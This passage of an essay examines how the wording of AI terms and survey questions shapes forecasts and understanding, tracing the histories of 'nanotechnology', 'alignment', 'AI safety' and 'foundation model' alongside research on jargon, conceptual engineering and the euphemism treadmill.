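If an occupation is just a collection of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so occupations can't be fully automated later than tasks. Different people answered the questions about tasks and occupations, so nobody necessarily contradicted themselves. But the groups were random and large, so chance differences between them are very unlikely to explain a gap of decades.

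Grace and colleagues say they don't know what caused the gap between the forecasts. The questions differed in more than the words "task" and "occupation", because only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. That instruction probably explains little of the gap, since the forecasts already differ at the 10% probability level (2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations), and few researchers can have expected science to break down within four years.

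A more plausible cause is that people asked about occupations had to think about specific ones first. They forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Someone who has just thought of a job that is very hard to automate may well give a later date for automating all occupations.

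Respondents may also have thought that occupations involve physical work and that tasks don't. But when asked which jobs would go last, the largest group, with 91 answers, named computer and mathematical occupations, which doesn't suggest that they were thinking mainly of manual work. Or respondents may have ignored the instruction about feasibility and imagined how long employers would take to replace everyone. To test these explanations, researchers could vary the word, the examples and the assumption about disruption separately. They could also show one person both definitions and ask whether the second event could come after the first.

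Even with the same definition, the form of the question greatly affected the forecasts. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until an event would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of happening. The others gave its probability within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For machines that could do every task, the forecast chance reached 50% in 17 years with the first method and 34 with the second. The forecast of 2047 combines the two.

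Respondents gave an average probability of 16.2% that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. A separate group, asked about the same outcome happening because humans couldn't control advanced AI, gave an average of 19.4%. The second scenario is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more probable. Perhaps mentioning a cause made the outcome easier to imagine.

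Not every change of wording affected the answers. Grace and colleagues defined "AI safety research" for respondents and asked how much society should prioritise it. In one version, the examples included work on bias in AI models. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want the term to cover such work, while others want to keep the field narrow. The answers did not differ significantly between the versions.

Different descriptions of advanced AI should sometimes produce different forecast dates. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median forecast gave a 50% chance that AI could do 90% of the tasks people are paid for within 25 years, and 99% of them within 50 years. These forecasts are consistent, because the last few tasks may be the hardest.

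### The cost of specialist words

New terms might make such forecasts clearer to specialists but harder for everyone else to read. Shulman and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement*, tested this with 650 adults. According to Ohio State News' *The use of jargon kills people's interest in science, politics*, each person read three paragraphs, on self-driving cars, surgical robots and the 3D printing of living tissue. Some people read versions full of jargon, and others read versions without it.

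Jargon made the paragraphs harder to process, even when the terms were defined. It also affected readers' sense of belonging to the scientific community, which in turn affected how interested they said they were and how well they thought they understood. In a companion paper, Bullock and colleagues (2019) explain these effects with the theory that people judge a message partly by how easy it feels to read. In their experiment, readers who struggled with jargon saw a technology as riskier and supported it less.

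So a glossary is not enough to make a text with new terms easy for a newcomer. But the participants saw the terms only once, in short paragraphs. An economist learns "total factor productivity" once and then uses it every week, and the experiment didn't measure what specialists gain from such terms.

The results also apply better to some AI terms than to others. Readers who don't know the word "foom" will notice that they don't, because it looks like jargon. "Transformative AI" and "slow takeoff" are made of familiar words, so people can read them easily and still misunderstand them. These terms would probably do well in a test of how smoothly people read, although Open Philanthropy and Arnold found that the familiarity of the words was the problem.

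How well a definition works also depends on how it is written. FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a way to compare definitions. The institute asked 250 people nine questions to measure their understanding of AI, then randomly gave each person one of five definitions. Anyone proposing a new term could test several draft definitions this way before publishing one.

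Jargon may put specialists off too. Martínez and Mammola (2021), in *Specialized terminology reduces the number of citations of scientific papers*, examined 21,486 articles about caves, which biologists, geologists and anthropologists all study, each with their own vocabulary. Articles with a higher proportion of jargon in the title and abstract had fewer citations.

Despite the title, this doesn't show that the jargon caused the difference. An article about a single species of cave beetle may need more technical words than one about cave conservation, and would interest fewer people even if written plainly. Plain writing doesn't always go with more citations either. *Ten Simple (Empirical) Rules for Writing Science* compared features of abstracts in several disciplines and found that following the usual advice went with significantly fewer citations for half of the rules, including those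 about brevity and clarity.

New terms can also reduce citations simply by making articles harder to find. *Title, abstract and keywords*, a guide for authors, recommends the most common term for a subject because other researchers will search for it. The problem gets worse when a field has many names for one thing. *A cross-sectional study of the number and frequency of terms* examined health journals from 2006 for the vocabulary of "knowledge translation", the effort to get research findings into practice. Fewer than half of the known terms for it appeared in articles on the subject, and only a few of the terms were more common there than in other articles. Another new name would have made searching even harder.

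### Do separate terms help experts?

None of these studies tests whether experts with separate terms agree more, or find their real disagreement sooner. Experts may not know how much they disagree. Grace and colleagues asked 671 researchers how much they thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when machines would be able to do every task. Only 10% said "a lot" and 44% said "not much", although the forecasts varied enormously.

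An experiment on this would be feasible. Researchers could ask AI experts whether AGI already exists, then put them in pairs, some with the same answer and some with different ones. Each pair would discuss the question in writing for half an hour, with one of three instructions assigned at random:

- use any words they like
- use a glossary that gives a separate name to each main meaning of "AGI"
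- avoid "AGI" and its synonyms, without a glossary

Afterwards, each expert would privately give probabilities for ten concrete statements, such as that a particular system could run a small shop for a year without help. They would also guess their partner's probabilities. If Maya gave the shop statement 70% and Tom guessed she had given it 90%, his error would be 20 points. A smaller average error would mean the pair had understood each other better.

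This is a better measure than how often the pairs agree, because a good glossary might reveal a disagreement between two people who had both said that AGI was here. The experimenters could also time how long each pair took to write down a statement they disagreed about. They could then check that settling it would change at least one person's original answer, as Chalmers's method requires.

The experiment would need about 64 pairs of experts in each of three groups, or 384 experts in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups. Half an hour's discussion is a lot to ask of busy people, but Grace and colleagues got 2,778 researchers to answer a survey, and graduate students could take part in a smaller trial first.

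If the pairs without a glossary understood each other as well as the pairs with one, experts would benefit from separating the meanings of "AGI" but wouldn't need new names for them.

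## Can a new word keep its meaning?

Even if separate names helped experts understand one another, the benefit might not last, because the person who coins a word has little control over how others use it. Arnold's "smooth" and "sharp" never replaced "slow" and "fast". "Transformative AI" did catch on, but within four years some people were using it for much smaller changes than Karnofsky had in mind.

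### Cappelen's argument

In his 2018 book *Fixing Language*, the philosopher Herman Cappelen gave a general reason to expect such disappointments. The book is about conceptual engineering, the attempt to assess and improve concepts. In a later reply to critics, *Conceptual Engineering, Topics, Metasemantics, and Lack of Control*, Cappelen explains that people can judge existing words and propose better meanings, but cannot control whether their proposals take effect.

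The argument relies on externalism, the theory that a word's reference depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. Someone who can't tell a salmon from a trout still refers to salmon by saying "salmon". Cappelen lists several things that help to fix a word's reference, all of them out of a reformer's reach:

- **The word's history**, including how people introduced it and passed it on. Nobody can change this, and much of it is unknowable.
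- **The pattern of its use over time**, which for an English word can mean billions of utterances. No speaker controls more than a tiny share of them.
- **The way these facts combine.** Even someone who knew them all wouldn't know how they add up to a meaning.

Cappelen thinks this is a good thing. English has a vast number of speakers with inconsistent aims, so "If English were easy to change, it would collapse."

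Cappelen's argument is weaker for a newly coined word, because the coiner knows its whole history and may have produced most of its uses. But if the word succeeds, other people's uses soon outnumber the coiner's, so the argument applies better as the word becomes more popular.

Cappelen doesn't advise reformers to give up. He compares them to people who think about crime in Baltimore. These people may be right that there should be less crime, even though their theories probably won't have a predictable effect on it. Pinder (2018), in *The Austerity Framework and Semantic Normativity*, finds the comparison unhelpful. Trying to reduce crime makes sense because there are sensible ways to do it, such as training the police better. If nobody has any idea how to change a word's meaning, it is unclear why anyone should try.

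### What a coiner can control

A writer or speaker can reasonably try to fix a word's meaning for a single text or conversation. Koch, Löhr and Pinder (2023), in *Recent work in the theory of conceptual engineering*, give the example of a football pundit who describes a type of fan who never plays but watches every match and knows every detail of the rules. The pundit calls these fans "statisticians", then argues that former players make better referees than statisticians do. Listeners can follow the argument, although the meaning of "statistician" in English hasn't changed. What a speaker means by a word can differ from what the word means in the language, and speakers have a good deal of control over what they mean.

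A small group can keep a word's meaning fixed for longer if its members hold one another to a definition. Cappelen's theory implies that astronomers could not change the meaning of "planet" just by voting on it in 2006. Pinder replies that once they had voted, they were right to use the new definition in their work, and would have been wrong not to, whether or not the English word had changed. Several philosophers explain this through social norms. They think a reformer needs to change what people feel entitled to say, which depends largely on what people expect of one another. An astronomer who called Pluto the ninth planet in a paper could expect a referee to complain, and that expectation would discourage most astronomers.

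In *Conceptual Engineering and the Politics of Implementation*, Queloz and Bieber argue that institutions can gain control over which concepts people take up, and that some professions have good reasons to allow this. But they think making new concepts easy to impose on everyone would go against liberal democratic politics. The "Super Intelligence" order fits this distinction, since federal agencies mostly obeyed it and California refused.

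Other critics doubt that reformers need to change what a word refers to. Koch and colleagues describe a thought experiment by the philosopher Jennifer Nado, in which a "God of Semantics" reveals that "marriage" can refer only to a union between a man and a woman, however people use the word. Campaigners for same-sex marriage would continue anyway, because they want people to classify same-sex and opposite-sex couples together. Similarly, Karnofsky wanted readers to think of a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, and would have had little reason to care if "transformative" turned out to refer to something else.

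These replies answer the more mysterious part of Cappelen's argument, but not the practical part. Readers learn words mostly from how other people use them, which the person who coined a word doesn't control. A word can therefore keep its defined meaning within a book or a profession while its meaning changes everywhere else.

### The euphemism treadmill

People who adopt a new word to escape an old one's bad associations also face the euphemism treadmill, in which the new word picks up those associations too. Pinker named it in 1994, according to *A diachronic evaluation of gender asymmetry in euphemism* (2021). Stollznow (2020), in *Ableist Language and the Euphemism Treadmill*, gives the series "latrine", "water closet", "toilet", "bathroom" and "restroom". *Names and Things* (1916), an article in a British medical journal, had already called the search for a milder word for madness "a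 Sisyphean labour". "Lunacy" had once suggested only the influence of the moon, and "insanity" only poor health, but people soon found "lunacy" as frightening as "madness", and "insanity" was becoming frightening too.

The euphemism treadmill operates only if people dislike the thing itself and not just its name. The linguist John McWhorter, quoted in Language Hat's *McWhorter on the Euphemism Treadmill*, says that opinions change more slowly than vocabulary, so the old opinions eventually attach to each new word. He considers regular replacement inevitable and healthy. If people dislike only the word, perhaps because it has been used as an insult, a replacement could last much longer.

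Psychiatrists have tested this by renaming schizophrenia. In 2011 the Korean psychiatric association replaced a name that meant "mind split disorder" with one that meant "attunement disorder", to reduce stigma. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2023) sorted nearly 9,000 online news articles by topic in *Data-mining analysis of media frame effects on social perception of schizophrenia renaming*.

| Name in the article | Years | Share about crime |
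|---|---|---|
| Mind split disorder | 2005–2010 | 11.5% |
| Mind split disorder | 2012–2018 | 59.7% |
| Attunement disorder | 2012–2018 | 52.5% |

The last two rows are the most useful because they cover the same years. Articles with the new name were almost as likely to be about crime as articles with the old one, so the new name did little to prevent that association. The new name didn't cause the increase, which Kim and colleagues attribute to reports of violent crimes by patients, including a killing near Gangnam station in 2016.

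Renaming had better results in Japan, where the term for schizophrenia changed from "mind splitting disease" to "integration disorder" in 2002. According to *Overview of Stigma against Psychiatric Illnesses and Advancements of Anti-Stigma Activities*, the proportion of patients told their diagnosis rose from 37% to 70% in two years. This is a benefit, though it mainly shows that doctors found the new name easier to say to patients. In *Changing the Name of Schizophrenia*, undergraduates had much the same attitudes to a patient whether the label was "schizophrenia" or the unfamiliar "salience syndrome". Some patients liked the unfamiliar name because nobody would know what it meant. One of them saw that this advantage would wear off and proposed inventing new names continuously.

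A euphemism can also make a worse impression than the word it replaces. Gernsbacher, Raimond and colleagues (2016), in *"Special needs" is an ineffective euphemism*, asked 530 adults to rank imaginary people as roommates, colleagues or pupils. The participants viewed the same person more negatively when the description said "has special needs" than when it said "has a disability" or named the disability. The study was done at one point in time, so it doesn't show whether "special needs" once sounded better. Baes and colleagues, however, found that between 1970 and 2016 the words near "mental health" became less pleasant, both in psychology articles and in general texts. The psychology result is more convincing, because in the general texts the words near "perception", a neutral comparison, became less pleasant too.

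All this suggests that a new word with a single meaning can end confusion lastingly, provided people don't start to use it more broadly too. It can also end dislike that was only for the old word, but dislike of the thing itself returns as soon as people recognise it under its new name.

### "Nanotechnology"

The engineer Eric Drexler has had to rename his subject several times. He took it from the physicist Richard Feynman, whom a Caltech article quotes as saying, "I want to build a billion tiny factories, models of each other". Drexler imagined molecule-sized machines that would build products with atomic precision, and he called this nanotechnology in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*.

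The Foresight Institute, which Drexler chaired for a time, credits the word "nanotechnology" to Norio Taniguchi, who used it in 1974 for precise semiconductor processes. Yet the institute describes atomically precise manufacturing as the term's "original meaning". Drexler had changed the word's meaning to this one, and other people later changed it again.

In *From Nanotech to Zettatech*, Drexler (2003) complained that researchers were applying the word "nanotechnology" to work on fine particles, thin fibres, chemistry and the etching of computer chips. The US government's National Nanotechnology Initiative, which began in 2001 with almost half a billion dollars a year, defined the field by size, roughly 1 to 100 nanometres. Most of the initiative's money went to projects with different aims from Drexler's, according to Foresight Institute's *An Overview of Nanotechnology*.

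Drexler (2004), in *Nanotechnology*, argued that the broad definition had let specialists attach Feynman's mystique to unrelated research. They then worried that public fear of Drexler's tiny machines would threaten their funding, so leaders of the field tried to narrow the word's meaning again, this time to exclude the machines. Drexler was not a neutral observer, and futurists had at first helped to widen the field. But there is other evidence that people chose the label for its benefits to them. *Hedging Your Bets*, a study of company executives, found that some claimed the label, some avoided it and some hedged, and that their firms' technical abilities did not fully explain these choices.

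Money is therefore the most likely cause of the broadening, but the word made it easy. "Nano" refers only to size, not to machines, factories or atomic precision, so a chemist who worked with particles 50 nanometres across could fairly use it.

Drexler tried several replacements for "nanotechnology". From the early 1990s he called the process "molecular manufacturing". In 2003 he accepted the broad meaning of "nanotechnology" and proposed "zettatechnology" for his own idea. "Zetta-" is the prefix for 10²¹, which is about how many separately designed parts a product large enough to hold might contain. Hardly anyone adopted the word. By 2013 he was writing about "atomically precise manufacturing".

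This history fits the prediction fairly well. "Molecular manufacturing" and "atomically precise manufacturing" have kept their meanings, and readers are unlikely to think either term covers products like sunscreen. But the new terms didn't make the idea more respectable. Drexler said that the public's main fears came from molecular manufacturing, and many laboratory scientists wanted nothing to do with it. The terms may also have stayed precise because so few people used them. A researcher seeking a grant had no reason to call a new coating "molecular manufacturing".

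### From "Friendly AI" to "AI notkilleveryoneism"

Yudkowsky introduced "Friendly AI" around 2001 for AI whose goals would make it good for humanity. He capitalised the "F" to show that he didn't mean a machine with pleasant manners. As with "the Singularity", readers could miss what the capital meant, and "friendly" was an oddly cheerful word for a matter of human survival.

"Alignment" avoided both problems. The computer scientist Stuart Russell was using the term "value alignment" by 2014, and MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, adopted "alignment" at about the same time. The word sounded like engineering and didn't suggest that the machine had a personality. Researchers in universities and companies took it up, and for some years people stopped confusing the idea with good manners.

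Chatbot developers later used "alignment" for training a model to follow instructions and avoid offensive answers, so an "aligned" model could again mean a polite one. In 2018 Christiano had tried to give the word a narrower meaning, in which an AI is aligned with someone if it is trying to do what that person wants. His definition is still used, but it is one of several.

The most likely cause is that the word is incomplete. An AI has to be aligned with something, and "alignment" doesn't specify whether that is a user's instructions, a company's policy or the good of humanity. Each group could therefore use the word for whatever it was working on. Companies also benefited from the word's reassuring associations, as LaCroix and colleagues argued.

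The meaning of "AI safety", which was in use throughout this period, also broadened. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, trace the term from concerns in the mid-2000s about hypothetical superintelligent systems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) concentrated on accidents in machine learning and treated protection from attackers as a separate, related subject. By 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* included malicious use, such as cyberattacks and disinformation. The most likely reason here is convenience, since governments wanted advice on all the risks of AI and needed a single term for them.

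Lin and colleagues want to restore the distinction between "safety", for unintended harm, and "security", for deliberate attacks. They give the example of a corrupted message. A checksum will usually reveal accidental corruption from noise on the line, but an enemy who alters the message can calculate a new checksum, so the sender needs a secret key. The distinction is useful for engineers because the two problems need different remedies. It is harder to apply when a criminal simply asks a chatbot for dangerous instructions and gets them. The criminal means harm but hasn't attacked the system, which has done something its developers didn't intend.

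People who worried mainly about extinction now lacked a word of their own, and around 2022 Yudkowsky and others began using the term "AI notkilleveryoneism", half-jokingly. The term is almost impossible to misunderstand, and no company will want to market a product with it. But it is also too silly for a government institute to use in its name, so it has remained a joke among people who already share the concern.

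The sequence counts partly against the prediction. "Alignment" removed one confusion but later acquired another, so a clear new word is not enough if people have reasons to stretch it. The evidence about dislike is less clear. The subject became more respectable while people were calling it "alignment", but professors and large companies also began to work on it then, which probably mattered more than the name. People who fear extinction are still ridiculed, whichever term they use.

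### "Foundation model"

In August 2021 more than a hundred researchers at Stanford University published a report on what they called foundation models. They meant models that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to a wide range of tasks. The term "large language model" was too narrow, because similar methods worked for images and other data. "Pretrained model" described how developers made such a model but not its role as a common base for many products.

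The name drew immediate criticism. At a Stanford workshop that month, the computer scientist Jitendra Malik called the models castles in the air, because they learned from text without experience of the world. Others suspected Stanford of trying to brand a field it hadn't created. The Stanford group replied that it had avoided the word "foundational". By "foundation", it meant that people would build on the models, not that the models were the basis of intelligence.

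The term spread anyway. Britain's competition regulator used it in a 2023 review of the market, and President Biden's executive order on AI that October defined a "dual-use foundation model". European legislators used "foundation model" in a draft of the AI Act, though the final version uses "general-purpose AI model". Researchers now also speak of foundation models for weather, robotics and biology. Some of these learn from only one kind of data, so "broad" is a loose description of their training data, but they usually serve as a base for several tasks.

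"Foundation model" has drifted much less than "alignment", probably because developers can check whether it applies. They know what data they used, and they can see whether other people are adapting the model. Stanford also set up a research centre with the term in its name, and the centre has kept publishing work that uses the original definition. The boundary is still vague because nobody has said how broad the data must be. Biden's executive order on AI dealt with this by adding conditions, including that a model have at least tens of billions of parameters (its adjustable numbers).

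Malik objected to the connotation of "foundation", which suggests something solid. The objection lost much of its force as companies built thousands of products on these models. The euphemism treadmill depends on people's opinion of a thing carrying over to its name, which can happen with praise as well as dislike. Here, people's opinion of the models improved until the flattering name seemed less strange.

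### Advice from forum debates

People who discuss AI on internet forums have raised more practical objections to new terms. One is that writers should use words as other people do. In a debate about whether "AI risk" should cover every way AI might cause a catastrophe, or only accidents in which an AI pursues the wrong goals, one participant said that "the ~5 people reading these comments" already had a clear name for each, but everyone else used a mixture. The participant was therefore sceptical of settling on definitions and trying to get others to follow them.

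Another participant found this odd, because the same person had objected to "slow takeoff" and recommended "continuous takeoff". That person replied that "slow takeoff" had no standard meaning to follow, whereas most listeners would understand "AI risk" in the narrower sense. This is a reasonable rule, but it requires knowing what most listeners understand. The other participant had been using "AI risk" in the broad sense for some time without anyone objecting.

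A second piece of advice is not to give up a word just because others are weakening its meaning. One reader said the same to Toner about "AGI". A forum participant added that some groups used the term for hype because it marked a useful distinction. If so, those groups would also use a replacement for hype if it marked the same distinction. The history of "alignment" supports this. But the argument is weaker if the replacement has a test that "AGI" lacks, because exaggeration would then be easier to expose.

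The remaining objection is about connotations. One commenter on Arnold's post about takeoff complained that even "smooth" and "soft" sounded too reassuring, as if ordinary people would have time to adapt. Someone replied that it was good to avoid misleading words but unwise to fight over a term's exact political implications, since this leads to "a bit of a red queen race", in which each side has to keep running just to stay in place. For example, if worried people adopted "runaway takeoff", their opponents could answer with "managed takeoff", and neutral readers would have to learn two loaded terms instead of one plain one.

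### What seems to keep a term stable

The histories suggest some conditions that help a term keep its meaning. For comparison, astronomers have largely kept to the definition of "planet" they chose in 2006.

| Term | Is there a test for applying it? | Does anyone maintain it? | Do people profit from stretching it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planet | Yes, with some hard cases | Yes, an international body of astronomers | Very little | Stable among astronomers |
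| Nanotechnology | Yes, but for size, not for Drexler's idea | Yes, but in the broad sense | Yes, through grants and investment | Much broader than Drexler's meaning |
| Molecular manufacturing | Fairly clear | A small institute | Very little | Stable but rare |
| Alignment | No agreed test | No | Yes, through reassurance | Several meanings |
| Foundation model | Partly | Partly, a university centre | Somewhat | Fairly stable |

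These are inferences from five cases, chosen because they are well known or instructive, and someone else might fill in the cells differently. The conditions also affect one another. People gain less by stretching a word that has a clear test, and an organisation is more likely to maintain such a word. "Nanotechnology" shows that this may not help the person who made the word famous, because the organisation may maintain somebody else's meaning. It also suggests another condition, that a word's parts should suggest its definition. "Molecular manufacturing" does this better than "nanotechnology" did.

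Profit may matter most, and it is the factor coiners can influence least. They can write a test and perhaps persuade a university or professional body to maintain it, but they can't stop a popular word from being worth money. Cotra's term "self-sufficient AI population" could help test this. It has a fairly clear test but nobody to maintain it, and a company would gain little by announcing that its machines no longer needed people. If profit is the main cause of drift, the term should keep its meaning even if it becomes popular.
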